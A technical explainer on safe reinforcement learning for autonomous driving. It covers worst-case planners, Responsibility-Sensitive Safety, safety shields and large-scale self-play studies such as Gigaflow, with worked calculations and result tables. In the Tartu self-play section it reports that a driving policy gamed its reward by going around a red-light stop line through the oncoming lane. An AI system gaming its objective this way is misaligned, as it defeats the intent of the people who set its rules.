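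The comparison with the deep Q-network is less conclusive. Leurent ran 100 simulations in a companion test on avoiding obstacles, but doesn't state the number for the intersection. If it was also 100, one planner crashed three times and the other never did. Even if both planners had the same crash rate, all three crashes would happen to the same planner about a quarter of the time. The deep Q-network also started with no model of traffic, and had an average of 1,058 collisions during training.

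The guarantee depends on the driver model, and Leurent doubts that a linear model can capture human behaviour accurately. Some of the mathematical conditions his performance bound requires don't hold even in his simulations. The method also can't protect the car from anything the model leaves out, such as a package falling onto the road.

### The freezing robot problem

Adding more behaviours to the set makes the planner safer against surprises but leaves fewer manoeuvres that are safe in every case. Suppose a car is overtaking another on a motorway, travelling 5 metres per second faster. Each car is 4.5 metres long, and the sideways gap between them is 1.5 metres. Just as they begin to overlap, the slower car swerves towards the other at 1.5 metres per second, closing the gap in one second. The overtaking car would need 1.8 seconds to get past at its current speed, or about 1.7 seconds to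 drop back if it braked at 6 metres per second squared.

A planner that considers this swerve possible finds a possible crash in every plan to overtake, so it stays behind every slow car. On the slip road, it waits for a gap so large that no driver could close it. In busy traffic, that gap may never come. This failure to act is called the *freezing robot problem*. Human drivers overtake anyway because they consider such a swerve very unlikely.

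Waiting doesn't really solve the problem either, because a car that stops at the end of a slip road could be hit from behind by an inattentive driver. If the planner includes that possibility, every choice has a crash as its worst case. It then rates a choice that crashes once in a million times no better than one that crashes once in ten. Leurent makes this criticism in his conclusion and suggests replacing the worst case with measures such as CVaR, which take probability into account. He also says he knows of no algorithm that guarantees performance on such measures when positions and speeds vary continuously, as they do in traffic.

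Accepting a larger $\delta$ can unfreeze the planner by shrinking the set of driver settings it considers. The benefit is limited in Leurent's method, where raising $\delta$ from one in a million to 5% makes the region for the driver's settings at most about 2.1 times narrower. If the driver model is right, the planner can therefore keep a high level of confidence with fairly little extra caution. Its caution depends much more on which kinds of behaviour the model includes, such as a driver suddenly leaving a lane after keeping to it for a minute.

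Some researchers have therefore weakened the definition of safety. *Passive motion safety* requires only that the car be stationary whenever a collision might happen. This lets it move among people whose movements it can't predict, as long as it can always stop in time. On a motorway, however, a stationary car is a hazard. A stricter version also requires the car to leave other drivers enough room to stop. Leurent points out that this effectively assumes other drivers will brake to avoid a collision when they can. The planner then no longer has to prepare for a deliberate swerve, so the car can overtake again.

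## Safety rules that check a learned policy

A worst-case planner works out every manoeuvre from a model of traffic, leaving nothing for a learned policy to choose. A compromise is to let the policy choose the manoeuvre and use fixed rules to determine whether the car may carry it out. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed such a design in 2016 to address the problem of learning from rare crashes.

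### Desires and the constrained planner

The design splits the policy into two functions that run one after the other:

$$\pi_\theta=\pi^{(T)}\circ\pi^{(D)}_\theta$$

The learned function $\pi^{(D)}_\theta$ takes in the traffic around the car and outputs a set of *Desires*. The function $\pi^{(T)}$, which involves no learning, turns the Desires into a trajectory. The Desires are a target speed $v$, a lateral position $l$ and a label $c$ for each of the $n$ other vehicles:

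$$(v,\,l,\,c_1,\ldots,c_n)\in[0,v_{\max}]\times L\times\{g,t,o\}^n$$

In the double merge, the options graph produces all these values. The labels $g$, $t$ and $o$ stand for "give way", "take way" (go first) and "offset" (keep a distance).

A trajectory consists of ten positions a tenth of a second apart, so it covers only the next second. The planner gives each candidate trajectory a cost, which rises as the car's speed departs from the target and as the car strays from the desired lateral position. The labels add further costs. Suppose the car's path crosses another vehicle's predicted path, and the car would reach the crossing at step $i$ and the other vehicle at step $j$. With $\tau=0.1$ seconds per step, the costs are

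$$\text{give way: }[\tau(j-i)+0.5]_+\qquad\text{take way: }[\tau(i-j)+0.5]_+$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. If a van will reach the crossing in 0.3 seconds and the car should give way to it, the cost depends on the car's arrival as follows.

| Car reaches the crossing after | Give-way cost |
|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.7 |
| 0.3 seconds | 0.5 |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.3 |
| 0.8 seconds or more | 0 |

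The half-second margin is therefore only a preference, and a large enough weight on speed could override it. Safety depends on separate hard constraints. The planner rejects any trajectory that leaves the road or brings the car close to where another vehicle is predicted to be at nearly the same time. It then picks the remaining trajectory that best fits its weighted preferences.

If the constraints prevent every crash, no episode incurs the crash penalty. All returns then lie between −1 and 1, so their variance is at most 1, compared with about 10,000 in the earlier example with a penalty of 10,000. The policy can learn from ordinary episodes when to give way.

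The constraints prevent every crash only if the planner correctly predicts how other vehicles will move. It checks one predicted path for each vehicle, so it can miss a collision with a van that unexpectedly speeds up.

### Inevitable collision states

Looking only one second ahead is also risky. Suppose the car travelling at 30 metres per second can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared, and a stationary queue blocks every lane ahead. The car needs about 56 metres to stop. Once it is closer than that, it is in an *inevitable collision state*, meaning that it will crash whatever it does, even though it hasn't hit anything yet.

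A planner that checks only the next second finds no conflict until the queue is 30 metres away. Even if the car then brakes as hard as it can, it hits the queue at about 20 metres per second. At the double merge's 16 metres per second, the same brakes would stop the car in 16 metres, which is also how far it travels in a second. The short trajectory would therefore have been much less of a problem in the 2016 demonstration than on a motorway.

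A safety check therefore has to keep the car out of inevitable collision states as well as crashes. Identifying all of these states takes far too much computation when there are many vehicles, as Krasowski, Wang and Althoff point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (2020). An easier check approves an action only if it leaves the car with a known way to stay safe, such as braking to a stop, though this also rejects some harmless actions.

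### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) bases a general safety standard on a requirement of this sort. The standard, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a mathematical version of the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Its aim is that the car never causes an accident. The car can still be in one, because a car with traffic on all sides can't escape if a neighbour swerves into it.

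The model formalises five rules:

- Don't hit the vehicle in front.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Don't assume that other drivers will give you the right of way.
- Take care where you can't see far.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

For the rule about the vehicle in front, the model assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. During a response time $\rho$, the rear car might still be accelerating at up to $a_{\text{max,accel}}$. After that, it brakes at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ or harder until it stops. If $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, the smallest safe gap is

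$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right]_+$$

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, the response time is 1 second, and the rear car might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. The rear car then brakes at 4 metres per second squared and the front car at 8. The gap has to be

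$$30+1+\frac{32^2}{8}-\frac{30^2}{16}=30+1+128-56.25=102.75\text{ metres}$$

When the gap becomes smaller than this, the rear car must make a *proper response*. During the response time, it may do anything as long as it doesn't accelerate too hard. It must then brake at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops first, it must stay there until the gap is safe.

The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions is by induction. The car sets off only when the gap is safe, and a collision can happen only after the gap becomes unsafe. When the gap first becomes unsafe, there is still just enough room for the proper response to prevent a collision. The response ends with the gap safe again or the car at a standstill, and the same reasoning applies from there.

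The car can calculate its response to each neighbour separately and follow the strictest one. This works because the rules were designed not to conflict. If they also required a car to speed up when another vehicle approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checks part of this reasoning by machine, using the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that the model is safe and optimal for motion along the lane. It also generates Python code from the proved model, so developers can compare the model with a simulator and trace any failure to an assumption.

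### A hundred metres in dense traffic

At 30 metres per second, a car covers 103 metres in about 3.4 seconds. If every driver left that gap and cars were 4.5 metres long, a lane would carry about 1,000 cars an hour. With gaps of 45 metres, or a second and a half, it would carry about 2,200.

If a car left a gap of 103 metres in the busier lane, other drivers would move into it. If one pulled in 50 metres ahead at the same speed, the gap would be unsafe, and with the minimum braking the car would slow from 30 to about 24 metres per second before the gap was safe again. It would have to do this each time someone pulled in. Joining the motorway would be even harder. If the same formula applies to the vehicle behind, a car merging at the speed of traffic needs about 210 metres of clear road.

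The result depends heavily on the parameters. The table changes them for two cars travelling at 30 metres per second.

| Assumptions | Smallest safe gap |
|---|---|
| Worked example | 103 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 159 m |
| Response time of 0.3 seconds | 70 m |
| Rear car brakes at 8 instead of 4 | 39 m |
| Response time of 0.3 seconds and rear car brakes at 8 | 11 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend the model by arguing that a self-driving car should use numbers near the bottom of the table, because they expect it to respond faster and brake harder than a typical human driver. They also argue that a careful car may merge even if others have to adjust, because a car that never made anyone adjust would block traffic. They want regulators to set the parameters, with different values for wet or icy roads.

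This is a reasonable reply to the objection that RSS must cause traffic jams. But a gap of 11 metres is safe only if the car responds in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 metres per second squared every time. The proof holds for any parameters, so it doesn't show that a particular choice is realistic.

### Taking unsafe lane changes off the menu

RSS doesn't depend on how the car makes its decisions, so engineers can use it to check a learned policy. A check that blocks or replaces unsafe actions is called a *shield*.

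*High-level decision making for safe and reasonable autonomous lane changing* (Mirchevska, Pek and colleagues, 2018) presents an early version of this approach for lane changes. It combines a learned policy with formal verification, so that the car can select only actions that pass the check. Althoff, who co-wrote the paper, developed the idea further with Krasowski and Wang in 2020.

Their policy chooses between changing to the left lane, changing to the right lane and continuing straight on. A safe form of adaptive cruise control, which stays in the lane and keeps its distance, is available as a fallback. Before each choice, the software tests the possible manoeuvres:

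1. It generates many trajectories of up to 2.7 seconds for the manoeuvre, discards those that the car can't physically drive, and selects the best of the rest according to a cost function.
2. It adds full braking to the end of the selected trajectory. The car never actually drives this part, which is there to test whether it could still stop safely.
3. It calculates every position that each nearby vehicle could reach, given its physical limits and some traffic rules, such as the ban on reversing on a motorway.
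4. It approves the manoeuvre if the car's path never overlaps these positions and ends in an *invariably safe* state, from which the car can stay safe indefinitely.

The third step is *reachability analysis*. The software cannot calculate the exact sets of reachable states for realistic vehicle motion, so it uses slightly larger sets.

Suppose a car is about to move left, and a van is 12 metres behind it in that lane, travelling at the same speed. A planner that considers only the van's most likely behaviour predicts that it will hold its speed, and approves the lane change. But if the van could accelerate at 4 metres per second squared, it could gain almost 15 metres on the car in 2.7 seconds. The van's reachable positions then overlap the car's path, so the shield blocks the lane change.

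The policy cannot choose a blocked action. For example, it might give probabilities of 60% to moving left, 30% to going straight on and 10% to moving right. If moving left is unsafe, the other two probabilities rise to 75% and 25%. If no manoeuvre passes the safety check, the cruise control takes over.

Krasowski and colleagues trained policies with and without the shield on 5.1 hours of recorded traffic from German motorways. In each scenario, they replaced one recorded vehicle with the learning car, which was given that vehicle's starting point and destination. Policies with the shield learned faster and caused no collisions in training or testing. In a preliminary comparison without the shield, the best learning method, PPO, reached the destination in 93.5% of test scenarios.

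Training without collisions is an advantage over cost limits, which allowed more than 1,000 collisions and departures from the road per training run in the COX-Q experiments. The lack of collisions is weaker evidence of safety on the road, because five hours of recordings probably include few drivers who do something the shield's rules assume is impossible.

The assumptions behind the shield are also optimistic. The reward uses a following-distance formula that assumes both cars can brake at 11.5 metres per second squared and the rear car responds in 0.32 seconds. At 30 metres per second, this gives a safe gap of 9.6 metres, less than a tenth of the gap in the RSS example. If the rear car could brake at only 8 metres per second squared while the front car braked at 11.5, the safe gap would be about 27 metres.

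Later work extended this approach beyond motorways. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, added a check for crossing junctions. Wang and Althoff checked the trajectory resulting from the policy's action and kept a fail-safe trajectory ready.

Another option is to leave unsafe manoeuvres out of the policy's choices from the start. *High-level Decisions from a Safe Maneuver Catalog with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) does this for merging. The learned policy makes only the high-level choice, from a catalogue of safe manoeuvres.

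### Shields that accept some risk

A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to disaster, however unlikely. On a real road, this could rule out almost every action. A shield could instead allow a small probability of a crash, but Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that such a shield can't have all the properties an engineer would want.

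A simplified example shows why. Suppose the car meets either a van or a lorry on each trip, with equal probability, and the permitted crash rate is an unrealistically high 50%. The car can wait, which is safe, or force its way in, which always causes a crash. A policy that forces its way in only with vans crashes on half its trips, and so does a policy that forces its way in only with lorries. Both are within the limit, but a policy that forces its way in with both vehicles crashes on every trip.

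A shield that observes only the current trip cannot enforce the limit without interfering with some acceptable policies, because it has no information about what the policy would have done with the other vehicle. If it allows forcing in with both vans and lorries, a policy can exceed the limit, and if it blocks forcing in with either one, it interferes with a policy that was within the limit.

Heck and colleagues add that the usual probabilistic shields don't guarantee any limit on the overall crash rate. These shields block any action that is too much riskier than the safest one available, but small risks that pass this test at every step can add up. One of the alternatives they propose keeps a running total of the risk taken and restricts the car to the safest actions once the total gets too high. Another starts out cautious and gradually permits more as it learns from records of past decisions.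 It does guarantee a limit on the overall crash rate, but it can need a great many records.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) prove in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that their shield permits every safe policy and no unsafe one. This seems to contradict the previous result, but their policy must specify in advance how it will divide its permitted risk among the situations that might come next. In the example, it could assign all the risk to vans and none to lorries. The shield would then let it force its way in with vans and make it wait for lorries.

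The main concern of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues is that shields usually need exact probabilities, which nobody has for traffic. Suppose engineers watch 1,000 van drivers and none of them speeds up to close a gap. The simplest estimate is that this never happens, but by the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%. The researchers instead use a range of plausible probabilities and plan for the worst one. In their experiments, a shield that used single estimates could break the safety limit, while theirs kept to it.

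A shield can also fail by checking too short a stretch of driving. A lane change is an option that lasts several seconds, and its first tenth of a second may look harmless even if it ends badly. Krasowski and colleagues check the whole lane change beforehand and don't let the policy abandon it halfway. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, instead train a network to estimate how likely an option is to stay safe until it ends. For an option $o$ that lasts $T_o$ steps, this is

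$$P(\text{safe}\mid s,o)=\mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{t=0}^{T_o-1}P(\text{safe}\mid s_t,a_t)\right]$$

If a lane change takes 40 steps and each is 99.5% safe, the whole manoeuvre is only about 82% safe. A shield that checked one step at a time would detect little of this risk.

The shield then multiplies the policy's probability for each option by the option's estimated safety and rescales the results to add up to 1. This discourages unsafe options without forbidding them. For example, the policy might give the lane change a probability of 70% and staying in lane 30%. If staying in lane is completely safe and the lane change has almost a one in five chance of breaking a safety rule, the shield lowers the lane change's probability only to 66%, so the car would still usually change lanes. If the lane change were only 1% safe, its probability would fall to about 2%.

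Ascari and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid city. The car had to reach a goal without entering squares occupied by pedestrians or, on the larger map, a military zone. On the smaller map, the car repeated its previous move 30% of the time, whatever the policy chose, as a crude form of inertia. The table shows how much the method reduced safety violations during training.

| Map and comparison | Safety network trained beforehand | Safety network trained alongside the policy |
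|---|---|---|
| Larger map, compared with a cost limit | almost no violations | 83% |
| Smaller map, compared with a cost limit | 99% | 80% |
| Smaller map, compared with a step-by-step shield | 98% | 75% |

The step-by-step shield checks only the neighbouring squares. With inertia, a car that tries to stop beside a pedestrian may still slide forward, so the shield may react too late. This is close to the problem of inevitable collision states, and the results suggest that checking whole options helps with it. But the options only took the car to the next intersection, and a grid has no braking distances or drivers who respond to the car. Ascari and colleagues name the CARLA simulator as a possible next test.

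### What the guarantees assume

A shield can protect the car only from vehicles it has information about. If the sensors miss the van, the software calculates no reachable positions for it and approves the lane change. Most experiments avoid this problem. Ascari and colleagues assume noise-free sensors and correct safety rules, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* takes the exact position and speed of every vehicle from the simulator.

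To handle sensing errors, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent systems to detect each object. They claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to validate the sensors for a rate of one death per billion hours. If the failures are independent, two systems that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which is within that target. However, fog or low sun could affect both systems at once, making the combined failure rate much higher.

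Sensors also can't detect a vehicle hidden behind a lorry or a building. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) includes road users who might be hidden and calculates where they could go. This addresses the problem in principle, but the car then has to avoid more possible movements.

The guarantees also depend on other drivers staying within assumed limits. If the front car in the RSS example brakes at 9 metres per second squared instead of 8, the rear car needs a gap of 109 metres. A rear car that kept exactly 103 metres and did only the minimum RSS requires would hit it at about 7 metres per second. The rear car could avoid the collision by braking harder, but the proof no longer guarantees safety. Looser limits would cover more behaviour but make the car more likely to freeze.

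*Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) argues that safe learning methods get their guarantees from idealised models, which don't easily accommodate randomness or real-world complexity. Its method uses predictions of what other road users will do to limit what the car tries while learning to cross junctions. This makes the check more practical, but a driver who doesn't behave as predicted can still cause a crash.

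The remaining assumption is that a safe action is always available. The induction behind RSS and the fallback in the lane-change shield both provide one, as long as the car starts in a safe state and everyone stays within the assumed limits. A single driver who exceeds those limits can leave the car with no action that passes the check.

In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) design a shield that accounts for situations where every action is too risky. They define the risk of a situation as the lowest probability of breaking a safety rule that any policy could achieve from there. In "critical" situations, some actions are too risky but others are acceptable. In "dangerous" ones, every action is too risky, although no rule has been broken yet. An inevitable collision state is an extreme case in which the risk is 100%. In dangerous situations,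 the shield allows only the least risky action, such as braking, which may at least make a crash less severe.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* mentions instability and sudden jolts when a car switches between a learned policy and a fallback controller of a different kind. Its method instead uses a safe-distance rule to choose among up to 11 networks of the same type.

### Whether the policy learns to be careful

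A policy trained behind a shield gets no data on what happens after a blocked action. In the lane-change example, rescaling gives the permitted actions probabilities of 75% and 25%, and the policy's original 60% probability of moving left has no effect. Training that uses the rescaled probabilities doesn't directly correct that 60%, so the policy may continue to favour moving into an occupied lane.

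If the shield sometimes fails, safety also depends on how often the policy attempts unsafe manoeuvres. Suppose the policy attempts an unsafe lane change in one decision out of 100, and the shield wrongly approves one in 10,000 of these attempts. At one decision a second, the car would make an unsafe lane change about every 278 hours, or every 14,000 kilometres at 50 kilometres per hour. If the policy attempted one in only one decision out of 10,000, that distance would rise to 1.4 million kilometres. Crashes would be rarer still, because not every unsafe lane change ends in one.

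Even if the policy never drives without the shield, it may still need to be careful by itself, because the shield can fail. Extra care doesn't help with every failure. The policy and the shield usually receive the same list of vehicles, so if a van is missing from it, even a careful policy may move into the van's path. Care helps more when the shield has a software fault or is built on the wrong limits for other drivers' behaviour.

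Another reply is to keep penalties for danger in the reward. Krasowski and colleagues still deducted 100 points for a collision. They also deducted points when the car was closer to another vehicle than the safe distance, and this deduction grew as the gap shrank, reaching 10 points at half the safe distance. An engineer could also deduct points whenever the shield blocks an action. The policy would then have a reason to avoid requesting such actions, although too large a deduction might make it avoid lane changes altogether.

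Developers could also train the policy without a shield in a simulator, where crashes harm nobody, and add the shield afterwards. Training would then include the results of the policy's mistakes, but it would lose the faster learning that Krasowski and colleagues observed with a shield, and crashes would become scarce again as the policy improved.

A policy that learns caution in this way still needs a shield. Krasowski (2024) argues in her dissertation that methods that rely on rewards or cost limits provide safety only on average, with no guarantee in situations unlike those in training. A shield can guarantee safety in a new situation, as long as its assumptions hold there.

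Developers can measure how careful a policy is by running it with the shield in simulation and counting how often the shield blocks its requests. Blocked requests are much more common than crashes, so estimating their rate takes less driving. If the shield blocks one in every 100 decisions, about 10,000 decisions, or less than three hours of driving, are enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 10%.

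## Large-scale self-play as a test of the case

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) suggests that rare crashes and crude rewards do not make naive reinforcement learning hopeless. It describes a policy trained at Apple on one hand-written reward, entirely in self-play, with copies of the policy driving all the other vehicles. The trained policy travelled over 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, counting any collision or departure from the road. The average US driver has one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres.

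### How Gigaflow trains a policy

The Gigaflow simulator runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, on eight graphics processors. A full training run takes under ten days and covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving. At the quoted cost of under 5 dollars per million kilometres, a full run comes to less than 8,000 dollars.

This scale weakens the argument that crashes are too rare to learn from. A policy that crashed as often as the average US driver would have about 2,000 crashes in 1.6 billion kilometres, so the argument does not hold for ordinary human performance. It still holds for the target that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had in mind, one crash per billion 400-metre episodes, because a policy that safe would have about four crashes over the same distance.

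Gigaflow's training worlds are variants of eight synthetic maps with 136 kilometres of road in total. Each road user gets a random destination and up to three waypoints. *TerraZero* (2026) criticises the synthetic maps and the uniform vehicle dynamics, although Gigaflow varies the size of its vehicles and how strongly they respond to the controls.

The policy has no list of manoeuvres. Every 0.3 seconds it picks one of 12 actions, each combining one of four rates of change in forward acceleration with one of three in sideways acceleration. It has to build lane changes and merges from long sequences of these actions. In one test, a blocked road forced several lanes of traffic into one. After 100 million training steps, summed over all vehicles, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After 10 billion, cars in the far lane sometimes merged, and after 100 billion, all of them merged reliably.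 A policy can therefore learn to merge without a separate manoeuvre layer, although such a layer may greatly reduce the training needed.

### A small crash penalty

Reaching a waypoint or the destination earns 1 point. A collision at speed $v$, in metres per second, earns

$$R_{\text{collision}}=-(\alpha+0.1\,|v|)$$

where $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 3 that the simulator draws for each vehicle. Other terms penalise leaving the road, crossing a stop line on red, harsh acceleration, reversing and poor lane position.

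Even with $\alpha=3$, a crash at 10 metres per second loses the car only 4 points, the same as missing four waypoints. A penalty that small would do badly in the 2021 audit of reward functions, and it is far smaller than one divided by the crash probability. But the penalty only has to outweigh what the car gains by taking a risk. The crash rate is probably low because a skilled driver in Gigaflow can nearly always reach its destination without hitting anything, so recklessness gains very little. Where safe driving means a long wait, the same penalty could be far too small.

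The team ran into this problem with red lights. At Gigaflow's discount factor of 0.999 per step, a ten-second wait cuts the value of a goal by about 3%, and a one-minute wait by about 18%. For a car with a low penalty for running red lights, a long wait could reduce the total reward by more than the penalty would. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore limited red lights to ten seconds in training. They report that the policy still waits at longer red lights in other simulators, and they attribute this to its reactive nature.

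### Which parts are naive

Gigaflow's objective is close to that of naive reinforcement learning, although the way it learns is much less naive. A crash is one penalty among several, with no safety constraint during training and no shield to block unsafe actions afterwards.

It uses PPO with a separate network that estimates the value of each state. The update depends on an action's *advantage*, which is how much better things went than that network predicted:

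$$\hat A_t=\sum_{k\ge0}(\gamma\lambda)^k\big[R_{t+k}+\gamma V(s_{t+k+1})-V(s_{t+k})\big]$$

With $\gamma=0.999$ and $\lambda=0.95$, a surprise six seconds after an action gets about 35% of its full weight, and one thirty seconds after gets about 0.5%. This removes most of the noise from distant events and leaves the value network to account for long-term consequences. The variance argument against raw returns therefore doesn't apply to such a method.

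The program also discards every step whose advantage is less than 1% of a running average of the largest advantages. This removes about 80% of the data, mostly uneventful driving, and more than doubles the training speed. Without the filter, the policy levelled off at a lower score in one of the tests and failed to reach up to 5% of its goals in time. Liu and Feng's method also keeps only the critical moments, but Gigaflow doesn't need a formula for what counts as dangerous.

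The other drivers are copies of the same policy, but they behave differently because each receives its own reward weights as an input, which the others can't observe. Some have only a small penalty for crashing, and a few will drive against the traffic. Up to 5% occasionally fail to detect other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. Dangerous situations are therefore far more common than on a real road, and the policy has to cope with drivers whose intentions are hidden. After training, an engineer can make the same network drive cautiously by adjusting its reward weights.

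### Three million kilometres, or twenty hours

To measure the distance between incidents, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues gave every driver cautious weights. They also removed the random disturbances to vehicle motion, used standard traffic lights, made vehicles appear 10 centimetres larger on each side, and let the policy act 15 times a second instead of about three. The implied average speed is only about 20 kilometres per hour. The result therefore applies to careful city driving among equally careful copies of the same policy.

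They also tested the policy in other traffic without further training. Two of the tests used scenes from real recordings, with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) controlling the other vehicles.

| Test | Amount of driving | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious copies | — | One incident per 17.5 years |
| Waymax, IDM traffic | 44,097 scenes of 8 seconds | 187 collisions, 5 judged avoidable and the policy's fault |
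| nuPlan, IDM traffic | 1,118 scenes | 15 collisions, none blamed on the policy |

The Waymax scenes add up to 98 hours, so the car had a collision about every half hour. Most were hardly its fault. In 41.7% of them, the car already overlapped another road user, typically a pedestrian, when the scene began, and the team blamed another 55.6% on unavoidable behaviour by the IDM vehicles, such as swerving into the car. But the five avoidable collisions alone amount to one every 20 hours, nearly 8,000 times the incident rate among cautious copies. The team judged fault itself in these scenes, whereas the nuPlan benchmark uses an automatic rule, which was stricter. The policy scored 98.4 out of 100 on nuPlan for avoiding at-fault collisions.

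The rates differ so much partly because they measure different things. Copies of a policy share habits, so each car usually predicts the others correctly. If they all let cars from side roads go first, they may never collide, although a human driver on the main road would expect to have priority. A low incident rate among copies shows that their habits are compatible with one another and that they control their vehicles well.

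Rule-based drivers react to the car but have habits it may never have encountered, and some cause crashes that no human would.

Drivers replayed from recordings can't react to the car, so researchers often count only collisions that the policy caused, which requires a rule for assigning blame.

None of these rates measures how often the car would crash among people who react to it. The tests also use different scenes and count different things, so a percentage from one and a distance from another can't be compared directly as measures of safety.

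### An attempt in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar approach, aiming to eventually put a car on the streets of Tartu, Estonia. They trained on a detailed map of the city with 436 kilometres of lanes. Their two policies are about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and trained on 630 and 57 simulated years of driving, compared with 9,500 for Gigaflow.

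Both did much worse than Gigaflow. On one set of routes in the CARLA simulator, they scored 29 and 30 out of 100, while Gigaflow scored 93. In Waymax, they collided in 2.2% and 4.3% of scenes, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow. Their smaller networks and shorter training may explain much of the gap. Gigaflow also trained on CARLA's own maps. The study is therefore weak evidence against Gigaflow's results, but its account of what went wrong is useful.

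In the Tartu simulator, a red light is a line across the lane entering the junction, and a car loses points for crossing it. The better of the two policies sometimes avoided the penalty by driving around the line in the oncoming lane. This behaviour accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers watched in CARLA. Most of the rest occurred because the two simulators define a violation differently.

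The policy also developed its own rules of priority. In 63 test scenes, two copies approached a junction or roundabout on a collision course, one of them from a side road with a give-way line. They never collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the line changed who gave way in only one scene. The reward didn't cover giving way, and the copies didn't need the human rule to avoid each other.

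The car treated pedestrians inconsistently. When one was waiting at a crossing, the car stopped 39% of the time. When one was already walking across, it stopped 14% of the time, passed behind them 71% and passed in front of them 15%.

In the training data, a car's safety also depended on the other driver. Each vehicle had a random collision penalty between 0 and 1. At least one vehicle had a penalty below 0.1 in 49% of collisions, compared with about 19% of random pairs. When one vehicle had such a low penalty, the other's penalty made little difference. This is a good reason not to expect Gigaflow's rate among cautious copies to hold in mixed traffic.

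Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies still collide and leave the road too often for use on real streets. The policies also assume perfect detection of other road users, which no real car has.

### Half an hour of human driving

One way to teach human conventions is to add a small amount of human driving data. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, began with an even simpler reward than Gigaflow's, giving 1 point for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. They trained for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving.

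For the versions with human data, they first trained a small policy $\tau$ to imitate recorded drivers, then kept it fixed during self-play. The training loss for the new policy $\pi$ includes a penalty for differing from it:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{PPO}}+\lambda\,\mathbb E\left[\sum_a\tau(a\mid o)\log\frac{\tau(a\mid o)}{\pi(a\mid o)}\right]$$

Here $o$ is what the car observes, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the imitator would wait 90% of the time and cut in 10%. Before weighting, the penalty is 1.76 for a policy that does the reverse and 0.37 for one that does each half the time. The policy can still depart from human habits if doing so earns enough reward.

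The table shows results from scenes of about nine seconds that the researchers hadn't used in training. The last three columns are for recorded traffic.

| Human driving used | Collisions among copies | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal with no incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
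| 3 hours | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. But the car also left the road about twice as often, so the share of scenes it completed without an incident hardly changed.

The clearest benefit of human data was less severe collisions. Without it, 23.3% of at-fault collisions changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2.0% in the version with human data that Cornelisse and colleagues analysed. In 10,000 scenes, the number of such collisions fell from about 50 to about one. The policy trained without human data also drove much faster, finishing in an average of 38 steps instead of 64. Cornelisse and colleagues link this to discounting, which rewards arriving as soon as possible, whereas people are usually content to arrive on time.

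One collision in 150 short scenes is still about one every 25 minutes of driving. In the 200 most difficult scenes, the at-fault collision rate with human data rose to 2.1–2.8%. Some of those collisions were probably unavoidable, because recorded cars cut in with almost no room.

Cornelisse and colleagues also trained policies against recorded traffic. These policies caused collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of scenes with recorded traffic, fewer than any policy in the table. When driving among copies of themselves, however, they had a collision rate of 0.8% to 1.2%, higher than that of the self-play policies with at least 30 minutes of human data. Which method looks safer therefore depends on the traffic in the test.

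*SPACeR* (2025) also keeps self-play close to human driving, but uses a large model of human behaviour as its reference. Its designers were concerned that policies trained only to maximise reward may behave unpredictably around people.

### Driving from camera images

All these policies receive a structured list of vehicles and road features. According to *Pictura* (2026), few if any on-board sensors could supply the information that large-scale self-play policies use. Training on images is difficult because rendering them and running a large network on them are both slow.

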